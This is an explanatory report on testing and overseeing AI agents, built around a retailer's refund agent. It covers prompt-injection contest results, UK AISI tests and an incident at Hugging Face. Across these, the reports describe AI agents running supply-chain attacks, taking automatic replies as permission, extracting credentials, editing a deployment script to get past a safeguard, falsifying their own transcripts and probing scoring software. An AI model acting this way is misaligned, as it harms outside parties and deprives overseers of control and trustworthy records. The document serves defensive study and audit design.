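Participants in the 2025 contest attacked AI agents by writing to them directly or by planting instructions in material the agents read. They tried, for example, to make a medical clerk's assistant reveal another patient's records. Gray Swan (2025) reports that they broke every model in every scenario. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the contest, gives success rates of 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for planted ones. For forbidden actions, such as an illegal purchase, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. A retailer that tests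 its refund agent only through the chat window would therefore miss the more effective kind of attack.

The organisers then collected 4,700 of the best attacks and tested them on 19 models. A single attempt made the models break policy in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and 10 to 100 attempts did so in nearly all of them. Developers have since replaced the models in that test, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so these rates don't describe current models.

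The later contest allowed only planted attacks, against agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take the harmful action and give the user no sign of it in its final reply. Code checked the action, and an AI model scored the reply from 0 to 10. The organisers carried over the pass mark of 7 from earlier contests and didn't tune it on the new data.

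This definition makes the published rates too low for a payments agent, because the money leaves whether or not the agent admits it. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest published rate, at 0.5%. Its reply passed the check in only about 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts.

Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, so their effort was uneven. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest attack success rate, received 19,600 attempts, while Opus 4.5 received 12,000. A few skilled people also strongly influenced the results. Dziemian and colleagues still think the ranking mostly reflects the models, because most models faced 130 to 160 different attackers and the ranking stayed largely stable throughout the contest. The organisers had also hidden the models' names.

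Attackers in the contest could read the whole conversation up to the attack, knew exactly which action the agent had to take and saw which tools it had used. The organisers also asked suppliers to switch off protective filters. A stranger who emails a retailer has none of these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn. The contest didn't test attacks spread over several messages, so the rates aren't an upper bound for those.

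### Why a low success rate is not safety

The pass@*k* formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, also gives an attacker's chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts. At the lowest rate in the contest, 0.5%, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 139 attempts and a 63% chance in 200. Keeping the chance below 1% over 200 attempts would require a success rate of about 0.005%, a hundredth of the best model's rate.

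The retailer has a problem even without a determined attacker. If one message in 1,000 is hostile, its agent will read six hostile messages a day, and 0.5% of them, or about 11 a year, will succeed.

Independence is a crude assumption, partly because the attempts were at different scenarios. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. If they spread their attempts evenly and those 13 scenarios were equally weak, the success rate would be about 1.4% in each of the 13 and zero in the rest. An attacker who made 200 attempts at a randomly chosen scenario would then have a 33% chance of success, about half the figure from the simple formula. An attacker who knew which scenarios were weak would have a 94% chance.

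The other 24 scenarios may not be safe either. If the attempts were spread evenly, each of these scenarios had about 324, all of which failed. By the 3/*n* rule, which applies when no attempt succeeds, the true success rate in each could still be 0.9%.

Attackers also learn, changing messages that fail and resending ones that work. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the same models, at least half worked again against the Claude and GPT models. Attackers can also develop an attack on one model and use it on another. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

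Ordinary security measures help the retailer. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, blocking a customer after five suspicious messages cuts an attacker's overall chance from 63% to about 2.5%, though the attacker can open more accounts. Capping payments also limits the gain from a successful attack. At the same success rate, an attacker earns an average of 25 cents per attempt with a 50-dollar cap and 25 dollars with a 5,000-dollar cap.

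### Newer rounds and developers' own tests

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, Gray Swan held further rounds of the second contest in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The scenarios were about irreversible harm, such as data destruction and unintended payments. Gray Swan has since begun a three-week public challenge against production harnesses, the software in which companies run their agents. These harnesses should be closer to what customers use than a bare model with its filters off.

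Researchers also increasingly use AI models as the attackers. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) concludes that "prompt injection is not solved". An existing automated attack succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios, while the researchers' own attacker, which adjusts to the agent's responses, succeeded in 6 with at most 25 queries. A report that gave only the first result would have shown only a third as many successful attacks.

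*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to produce content it should refuse. Three recent Anthropic models resisted most attacks, but at least one kind of attack succeeded more than 10% of the time against each of them. The study counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five AI judges from different companies agreed.

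Developers publish their own tests in system cards. In GPT-6 Astra's card, OpenAI reports that the model stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, Codex, and counted the cases of serious misbehaviour. Socket, a software security company, gives the counts in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* as 34 for Astra (about one task in 1,600) and 73 for Sol (about one in 740). In one case, Astra extracted a service credential and used it to read Slack messages, and in another it changed a deployment script to get round a safeguard. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol did, even though it had fewer flagged cases overall.

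### The UK test of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, AISI published a test in which Astra did much worse than Sol. The test measured how often a model, without being asked, carries out a supply-chain attack, which is an attack on a target through software the target uses. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

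Each model received a difficult hacking exercise with a list of machines it was allowed to attack. In most scenarios it started from notes on a long series of failed attempts, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. AISI tested whether the model would then attack outsiders, such as the people who maintain open-source software. Other AI models simulated every response to the model's actions, so no real project was at risk. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity.

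An AI model wrote 100 scenarios, with guidance on which situations were likely to bring out the behaviour. AISI ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, in none. Some runs used up their budget before reaching that stage, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

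The 29.2% is therefore the rate in situations designed to bring out the behaviour, without the usual filters. A company can't infer from it how often Astra would attack a stranger during ordinary work. OpenAI's system card covers ordinary coding tasks, so both results can be right. Astra may misbehave less than Sol on those tasks and more when it is stuck on a hacking task.

AISI also tried a simple fix in the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early testing. Astra made the full attack in 26 of 50 runs before the fix, and in 4 of 49 after AISI added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. That is a large improvement, but with so few runs the remaining rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

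In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The test software always gave the same automatic reply, telling Astra to continue and use its best judgement. In 44% of runs Astra treated this as permission, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automatic. A company that runs agents overnight with a similar automatic reply should change that reply to a refusal.

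The main doubt about the results is whether Astra behaved differently because it detected the simulation. It often wrote about whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes gave the simulation as its reason for attacking. But it also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and some of its evidence for a simulation was wrong. For example, it wrote that a 64-character code had 63 characters and must be fake. Souly and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the increase from Sol to Astra comes from Astra detecting the simulation.

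In December, AISI published a test of whether AI models could break into a network when told to. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run cost 429 dollars for GPT-6 Astra and 168 dollars for GPT-6.2 Astra. Safeguards were off, no security staff responded, and a faulty router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, a red team that set its attacker's budget a year ago probably assumed a weaker or more expensive attacker than the retailer may face now.

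### Three objections to red-teaming

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* cites a 2024 paper by Feffer and colleagues whose title asks whether red-teaming is a "silver bullet or security theater". One reason for suspicion is that red-teaming is not standardised. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 1.0% of the time in the public contest and 11.1% of the time in *Beyond Instruction Override*, which used a selected set of attacks and a different definition of success. Results also depend on how success is judged. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of planted instructions, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time according to an AI judge and 15.4% according to a rule-based check.

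*Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) applied two judges to the same 14,560 runs. The judges reported similar rates of full success, 5.6% and 5.3%, but one found partial compliance in 2.0% of runs and the other in 7.3%.

A small test can also produce a perfect score. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that hand-made attacks on two recent models in a web browser succeeded in none of 16 attempts per model. Before the researchers excluded a banking task, one of 24 attempts had succeeded against each model. Even without that task, 16 failed attempts can't rule out a success rate of 17%.

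Comparisons within one exercise still seem sound, because every model faces the same judge and rules. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that the sharp differences between models can help customers choose. A retailer can make such comparisons by using the same testers, budget and judge before and after each change to its agent. But because results depend on the test, a rule such as "approve any agent below 1%" has no fixed meaning, and a supplier could meet it by choosing an easier test.

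Critics also object that the tested company often commissions or helps to design the test. Anthropic proposed the second contest and commented on its design, and its models had the three lowest success rates. Labs that co-sponsored the first contest got the full data, and seven of the 22 models stayed anonymous at the labs' request. An outside evaluator that depends on a developer for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing and security, which Irregular says is reflected in how deeply it could test.

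Some features of the contests limit this influence. Participants earned money by breaking models whose names they didn't know, so they had no reason to spare a sponsor. In 2025, AISI staff decided the appeals. Cooperation also gives testers access they couldn't get otherwise. AISI could read Astra's full reasoning only because OpenAI allowed it, and AISI still published an unfavourable result. The danger of such influence is probably greater inside an ordinary company, where a project team may hire the testers, set their scope and receive the only copy of the report. The retailer can reduce it by having the testers report to whoever accepts the risk, and by attaching the agreed scope to the approval.

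The hardest objection to answer is that red-teaming can't find failures nobody thinks to test for. AISI built its Astra test after agents had already attacked outsiders in real incidents, so it was looking for a known fault. Souly and colleagues say they targeted one type of behaviour and are very unlikely to have found every relevant kind. In its summary of the results, AISI calls detecting new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question".

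Repeated contests with new scenarios help, because hundreds of strangers will try things that five employees wouldn't. But the contestants still work within scenarios that the organisers wrote. In the second contest, the attacker controlled one fixed piece of text and had one turn, so an attack that needed two documents and a week couldn't have won. This is a good reason to keep limits that work even if nobody foresaw the attack, such as the cap on refunds.

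### Which findings should change permissions and which should block release

A single confirmed success can justify action even if the success rate is tiny, because it shows the retailer that the harm is possible. If software outside the agent can contain the harm, the retailer can change the agent's permissions and go ahead after a retest. If not, it should hold the release. The findings below are examples for the refund agent, and the second and fourth resemble cases that Socket describes in OpenAI's simulation.

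| Finding | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A planted message wins an undeserved refund within the cap | Lower the cap, or have staff approve refunds of that kind | The loss is small, and software can limit it |
| The agent finds a credential and uses it to read staff messages | Remove the credential from its reach | Its job doesn't require the credential |
| A planted message makes it reveal another customer's address | Block release until its account can open only the current customer's record | Nobody can take back disclosed data |
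| It turns off its own approval step | Block release until it cannot change its own controls | Other limits may depend on that step |
| It exceeds its task with no attacker involved, and only its instructions forbid this | Block release until software enforces the limit | Instructions reduce such behaviour but don't reliably stop it |
| It reaches a live system during the test | Stop the test | The isolation has failed, so further attempts could do real harm |

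Developers face the same choice on a larger scale. OpenAI concluded in *path to astra* that GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability met the company's "critical" threshold. It released the model after requiring safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, but suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian news report, attributes the suspension to the kind of behaviour AISI had found, although OpenAI's explanation also included deception.

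If the testers find nothing, the retailer should record how many attempts they made, what they knew and which attackers they left out. Even if 0.5% of attacks on an agent succeed, the rate for the best model in the March 2026 contest, there is a 37% chance that 200 independent attempts will all fail. A clean report from a test of that size is therefore a poor reason to raise the refund cap.

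## Whether the records let someone else check what an agent did

If an attack on the refund agent succeeds, the retailer has to find out what the agent read, what it paid and who allowed it. The retailer's engineers may manage with incomplete evidence because they know the system. But the records also have to make sense to a regulator or a customer's lawyer without help from the people who run the agent.

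### What one refund should leave behind

Infosecurity Magazine's October 2026 article *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* casts doubt on whether security teams can prove what an agent did, even if they can say what it is allowed to do. It recommends that records identify the agent and its owner, the permissions in force when it acted, the rule or person that allowed the action, and the material it had read. The retailer also needs the versions of the model, instructions and returns policy, the result of each tool call, and every error or refusal. Refusals often come before any harm, so the retailer should know, for example, if an agent has tried and failed to open ten other customers' records.

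The invented log below covers one 80-dollar refund, for an agent that must ask a clerk before it pays more than 50 dollars.

| Time | What the log holds | Which system writes it |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Refund agent 2 starts case 48213 for the returns desk. Owner: returns manager. Model version, instructions version 14, payment limits version 5 | Control software |
| 09:14:05 | The agent reads the customer's message (copy kept, marked as outside text) | Control software |
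| 09:14:07 | Order lookup: jacket, 80 dollars, delivered 19 days ago | Order system |
| 09:14:09 | The agent reads returns policy version 7, which allows 30 days | Control software |
| 09:14:12 | Fraud check: passed | Fraud system |
| 09:14:15 | The agent requests an 80-dollar refund. Held, because it exceeds 50 dollars | Control software |
| 09:21:40 | Clerk 31 approves. Copy kept of what the screen showed | Approval system |
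| 09:21:42 | Payment request sent. Error: no reply within ten seconds | Control software |
| 09:21:53 | Status check: one payment of 80 dollars completed | Payment system |
| 09:21:56 | The agent tells the customer that the refund is on its way | Control software |

An outsider can see from this log that the policy allowed the refund, that the fraud check came before the payment, and that a clerk approved the amount. If the log left out the status check at 09:21:53, the outsider would see a failed payment followed by a message promising the money, and couldn't tell whether the retailer had paid once, twice or not at all.

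The agent must not be able to edit any of this. Software outside the agent should therefore write the entries, using an account the agent can't reach, to storage that accepts additions but no changes. The retailer can also make later changes visible by giving each entry a fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *e*ᵢ is the *i*th entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the fingerprint of the entry before it, and *H* is a function that gives a different code if anything in its input changes. If somebody alters the fraud check in the fifth entry, none of the fingerprints from there on will match. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute all the fingerprints, so the retailer should copy the latest one to another system every hour or so. The chain doesn't detect an entry that was false when the software wrote it.

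### The agent's own account

A busy manager will probably read the agent's last message and skip the log, but that message is poor evidence of what the agent did. In the 2026 public contest, Dziemian and colleagues found that attackers could get every model to do something harmful while its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

Descriptions that an agent writes as it works can mislead too. During the attack on Hugging Face, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a change to a private code repository and gave the change a harmless-sounding but inaccurate description. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that an AI model METR was using to read the transcripts then described the episode without making clear that it was malicious.

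An agent's private reasoning can be more candid, as when OpenAI's agents wrote openly about tricking the software that scored their test. But a retailer often won't have this evidence, because model suppliers typically don't show customers the raw reasoning, as Dziemian and colleagues point out. For the refund agent, the best evidence that a customer got 80 dollars is the payment company's record.

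### Logging, reconstruction and audit

Logging means only that software records events. Reconstruction means that someone can put entries from several systems in order and explain what happened. In an audit, someone independent of the operator decides what to examine and judges it against a standard, such as the returns policy.

The retailer could log its agents' actions and still leave a reviewer unable to reconstruct what happened. If the payment system's clock runs ten minutes slow, the 80-dollar payment will seem to come before its approval. If three agents share one account and the log records only the account, the reviewer can't tell which agent paid. OpenAI had this weakness, since many of its research workloads used the same credential for Artifactory, the internal software store through which its agents escaped.

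Reconstructing every refund also wouldn't count as an audit if the refund team did all the checking. An outside auditor would start from evidence that the team doesn't control. The auditor could draw 300 refunds at random from the bank's statement and look for each in the agent's log, because a sample drawn from the log would never reveal a missing refund. If all 300 are there, the log could still be missing up to 1% of refunds, or 60 a day, by the 3/*n* rule.

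### What the Hugging Face records showed

Investigators had records from both ends of this attack, since OpenAI ran the agents and Hugging Face ran the systems they broke into.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | Its platform logs, and the agents' logs from an outside computer they had taken over | Internal logs, the agents' reasoning, and files they had stored elsewhere | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files |
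| What it established | About 17,600 actions, and the data and credentials the intruders reached | A chain of events going back to 20 April, and the link to Hugging Face | How the agents communicated, and why they joined the attack |
| Time taken | Hours for the first analysis, though a detailed timeline came later | One day from the alert of 19 July to the link, and five more weeks to a full report | Six days on site between 29 July and 16 August |
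| What stayed uncertain | Which model was responsible, until OpenAI came forward | How staff had handled early warnings, which it was still reviewing | Whether the records were complete and unaltered |

Neither company could have solved the case from its own records alone. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the intruder's route, but Hugging Face could not name the model. Four days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the theft and had seen the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.

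OpenAI had much better evidence on its own server, where agents had been posting messages about the attack, but it didn't copy those messages until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but METR's investigation didn't cover the new safeguards.

#### Missing records

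METR got better evidence only because it kept asking for more. On its first visit, it worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection favoured agents that joined the attack, so it would have been a poor basis for estimating how many refused. By the third visit, OpenAI had supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board.

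To find out how much was still missing, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that it had records of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With 100 messages, the margin of error is about six points either way. Resets of the agents' computers had wiped parts of many transcripts. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times.

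#### Altered records

Some of the agents learned to falsify their transcripts. They took over part of the system that carried out their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while another ran. In one case, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small, obvious tests, though METR can't rule out having missed subtler ones.

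OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its automatic graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Perhaps OpenAI means that no agent edited the stored log, which accurately recorded what the agent's computer returned, even when that was false. If so, storage that an agent can't alter wouldn't have prevented the problem. This is why the payment result in the retailer's log comes from the payment system.

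METR also couldn't rule out that agents had edited the message board. It saw failed attempts to edit it and thinks successful ones are unlikely. But agents had gained administrator access to the server by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board.

#### Disagreement about motive

Investigators still disagree about what the agents were trying to do. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, quotes Hugging Face's view, inferred from the agents' actions, that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR also read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked. OpenAI had the reasoning too, but still describes an attempt to find or steal solutions.

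How to prevent this behavior depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they were looking for solutions, OpenAI could make it less likely by keeping solutions off the internet. That would do little if they were trying to understand the scorer, particularly since METR found that many of them believed their tasks were impossible to solve honestly.

### Who gets to check

METR worked largely on OpenAI's terms. The two agreed on seven questions, six of which closely matched ones METR had already published, but OpenAI chose the dates in scope, supplied the data and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR's private report had over 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR couldn't test the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down. METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models but no payment. It says OpenAI removed nothing important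 without an acknowledgement, but admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some of its editorial decisions.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, called these terms extremely restrictive and wants investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. That seems the right standard for a serious incident, although such an investigation would be slower. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months and that narrower early ones could establish basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

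Even complete access to the agents' records would not have shown why on-call staff let the tests continue after the alert of 27 June. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators should examine managers' decisions and the design of the environment as well as the models' behaviour. The retailer should therefore record its own decisions alongside the refund log, including who raised a payment limit, who dismissed an alert and the reasons they gave.

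#### Legal duties

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, unless other law provides otherwise. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for listed uses to December 2027 and amended other parts of the Act, so a company should check the current wording before it sets a retention period. These articles would apply to the tool that ranks job applicants, but probably not to the refund agent, because paying refunds isn't a listed use.

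Six months is a sensible minimum for keeping logs, even for systems that the Act doesn't cover. OpenAI's alert came 90 days after the earliest event in its timeline. In another case that Infosecurity Magazine describes, an OpenAI agent bypassed access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June and opened non-public files, but the agency responsible didn't hear about it until 10 September, 84 days later. A company that deleted its logs after 60 days would have lost the records of the earliest events in both cases.

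A rule can require logs to be kept without giving anyone independent the right to read them. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, says that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident but that EU rules require no independent investigation. Officials in California said the incident didn't meet their threshold for mandatory reporting. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable under the EU AI Act but warns that future ones may not be. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

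Illinois is due to introduce independent audits in 2028. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on AI that provides for internal controls and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, so a company that disliked its auditor's conclusions could presumably leave without breaking the law. Singh (2026) writes in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees. OpenAI also supports mandatory independent verification in the FRONTIER Act, a US bill.

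These measures are aimed mostly at AI developers, so a retailer can't count on them to get evidence about its own agent. The Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026), an article for company lawyers, notes that investigating a fault in a supplier's system may depend on a contractual right to its technical records. The retailer should negotiate that right before buying the agent.

#### What developers publish

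The index of 30 agents showed that customers can see little of developers' own testing. Developers' one reasonable excuse is that a detailed account of an agent's weaknesses could help attackers. In January 2026, NIST asked which kinds of disclosure could create new vulnerabilities.

As a compromise, the organisers of the 2026 contest published their testing software and 95 attacks that had worked on one open model but on none of the closed ones. They gave each developer the attacks on its own models, and gave the British and US government institutes the full set. A developer could similarly publish its agent-testing methods, the number of attempts and the results, and show the successful attacks only to evaluators.

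### What the records cost

Storage is the smallest cost for a refund agent. If each refund produces 200 kilobytes of text, 6,000 refunds a day produce 1.2 gigabytes, or about 220 gigabytes in six months. At an illustrative price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, the retailer would pay less than 5 dollars a month to store six months of records. If the agent works by looking at a screen and each case also produces 50 half-megabyte screenshots, six months of records take up 27 terabytes and cost about 550 dollars a month.

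Reading the records is expensive. METR estimates that it spent about $400,000 worth of computing on its analysis, or roughly $300 per transcript, though the total also covers the message board. The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave most of the reading to AI models, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One model missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for this work, the same model that ran about 5% of the attacking agents, and can't rule out that the model misled it.

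Hugging Face first tried to have commercial models read its logs, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then used an open model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The retailer should choose and test a model to read its logs before it needs one.

The refund agent's logs are short and regular enough for ordinary code to check every one. A few rules, such as "every payment must follow a passed fraud check in the same case" and "no case may have two payments", would cover the main risks. Clerks would then read only the cases that break a rule, plus a random sample. This approach works less well for an agent that does varied work. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that the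 successful path was "hidden inside the noise" of thousands of failures.

Someone also has to act on what the checks find. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. Pausing by default matters more than the speed of the response. On 27 June, staff looked into the alert and let the tests continue. Under the new rule, they would have needed a reason to let them continue.

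#### Secrets and staff privacy

Logs can become targets because they collect valuable information in one place. On 19 July, agents running on another OpenAI model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in readable storage and used them to regain administrator access. If the retailer's log contained the payment account's password, anyone who could read the log could make payments. The log should identify which credential the agent used without including the credential itself.

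The log also records what the staff do. It can show that clerk 31 approved 200 refunds in an hour, which helps the retailer find approvals given without thought. A manager could use these figures to rank clerks by speed, and clerks who know this will approve faster and check less. In its January request, NIST asked whether monitoring agents raises legal or privacy problems, so the US government didn't consider the matter settled. The retailer could store clerks' names separately from their numbers and let only investigators match them.

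### What a low-risk pilot needs to keep

The summariser needs a much shorter record because it can't change anything and the case files it reads already exist elsewhere. The authority ladder in FedScoop likewise includes full logging only once a system can act.

For a 12-week pilot with 20 users, the retailer could keep:

- the owner, the approved use, the users and the end date
- the account's permissions, with proof that it can only read cases
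- the model and instructions in use, with the date of each change
- the time, user and case number for each summary
- errors that staff report, and what the team did about them

The case numbers are worth keeping because faults may be found late. If staff discover in week ten that the summariser leaves out earlier refunds, the retailer can find every case it has handled since week one and check whether anyone relied on a bad summary. With 20 users each producing 30 summaries a day, five days a week, that would be about 30,000 cases. Recording the dates of model changes can shorten the check, since if the fault began with an update in week eight, staff need to recheck only about a quarter of the cases.

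The retailer doesn't need to keep a copy of each summary if staff already save it in the case file. It should not copy the full cases into the pilot's log, since that would create a second store of personal data to protect. The Legal 500 also advises companies to keep suppliers' notices of changes and a record of their own decisions in response. For the summariser, that might be one email and a one-sentence note that the 30 test cases still passed.

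A benefits office that used the same summariser would need more records. If clerks decide claims mainly from the summary, an applicant who appeals will need to know exactly what the clerk saw. The office should therefore keep each summary, the version of the file it came from and the clerk's decision until the time for appeals has passed.

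## What it costs to delay low-risk uses

A reviewer could check the summariser's short record in an afternoon. If the request waits three months for a committee, the delay harms the retailer in several ways, most of which never appear in a budget.

| Cost | What happens at the retailer | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Work not saved | Staff keep reading whole case files | Time per case, with and without the tool |
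| Learning postponed | Managers find out three months later whether the summaries are any good | Date of the decision to expand or stop |
| Unapproved tools | Staff paste cases into a public chatbot | Network logs and expense claims |
| Reviewers' time | Lawyers and engineers discuss a summariser | Timesheets |
| Ideas dropped | A team gives up and doesn't ask again | Withdrawn requests |

Reviewers' time is the easiest cost to estimate and usually the smallest. Five reviewer-days at 50 dollars an hour cost 2,000 dollars, though those reviewers then have less time for the refund agent. The value of the lost work is much harder to estimate because it depends on how much the tool would have helped.

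### What ordinary AI tools are worth

The firmest evidence comes from software developers, whose output is fairly easy to count. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three experiments in which companies gave some developers, chosen at random, an assistant that suggests code as they type. Across 4,867 developers, those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks. The standard error is 10.3 points, so the true gain could plausibly be from 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more. Like a low-risk office tool, the assistant only makes suggestions, which a person can ignore.

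*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports larger gains, but they shrink by the time software reaches customers. The study compares developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works, gives the figures for projects and releases.

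| What the researchers counted | Change with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Saved code changes, with suggestions as the developer types | 40% more |
| Saved code changes, after adding agents that work alongside the developer | 140% more |
| Saved code changes, after adding agents that work on their own | 180% more |
| Projects | 50% more |
| Releases | 30% more |
| Total use of apps in four large app marketplaces | No increase |

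Developers in this study chose when to adopt a tool, and some may have done so just as they started a busy project, which would inflate the effect. The randomized experiments avoid that problem. Their estimates range from 6% to 46%, which includes the 40% that Demirer and colleagues found for the same kind of tool, so the two studies' results don't really conflict for the simplest assistants. It is harder to explain how a 180% rise in coding can produce only a 30% rise in releases.

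Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still have to do, such as deciding what to build. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two count equally (an assumption made here for illustration), the standard formula for output with that elasticity is:

*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

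Here *A* is the part of the work that AI does and *H* is the human part, and both start at 1. If *A* rises by 180%, to 2.8, and *H* stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Raising *A* further can never bring that gain above 26%. But if *A* rises to 2.8 and *H* rises by 10%, output rises by 36%.

The same limit applies to the summariser. If a refund waits two days for a supervisor, a clerk who reads the case five minutes faster doesn't get the money to the customer any sooner. The clerk can handle more cases, but this lengthens the supervisor's queue.

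The table also suggests that delaying the simplest tools loses the least benefit per person. The largest gain comes when developers add agents that can change code themselves, and those need more review. A company therefore can't assume that its quick class holds most of the value of AI. But that class probably holds most of the requests, and some of its tools have a great many users. Gerut reports that each of the 250,000 store workers at Lowe's has an assistant with product knowledge, which a Lowe's executive called the company's fastest-adopted technology so far. He gave no figure for the time it saves, but if it saved each worker one minute a day, a delay of 60 working days would have lost 250,000 hours.

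### Sixty days for 500 staff

Suppose 500 staff are waiting for a tool that would save each of them 20 minutes a day. That is slightly less than the two hours a week that the State Department estimated for its own tool. A delay of 60 working days would lose 10,000 hours of staff time, worth $500,000 at $50 an hour.

The true saving might be much smaller. In the GitHub data, releases rose by about a sixth as much as coding did. If the gain in office work shrinks in the same proportion, the 20 minutes saved become about three, and the delay loses the company 1,500 hours, worth 75,000 dollars. The company also saves about 30,000 dollars in licence fees while it waits, at 20 dollars per person a month. That is small next to the higher estimate but offsets 40% of the lower one.

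These sums assume that a 60-day delay means 60 fewer days of use. That seems right for AI tools, since a better one will probably replace the summariser on about the same date no matter when the company starts using it.

The risk that a team drops its idea while waiting can add as many lost hours as the delay itself. If the tool would have been useful for two years (480 working days), it would have saved 80,000 hours at 20 minutes per user per day. A 10% chance that the team gives up therefore adds an expected loss of 8,000 hours. BCG says that slow reviews lead teams to abandon good ideas, but gives no figure for how often.

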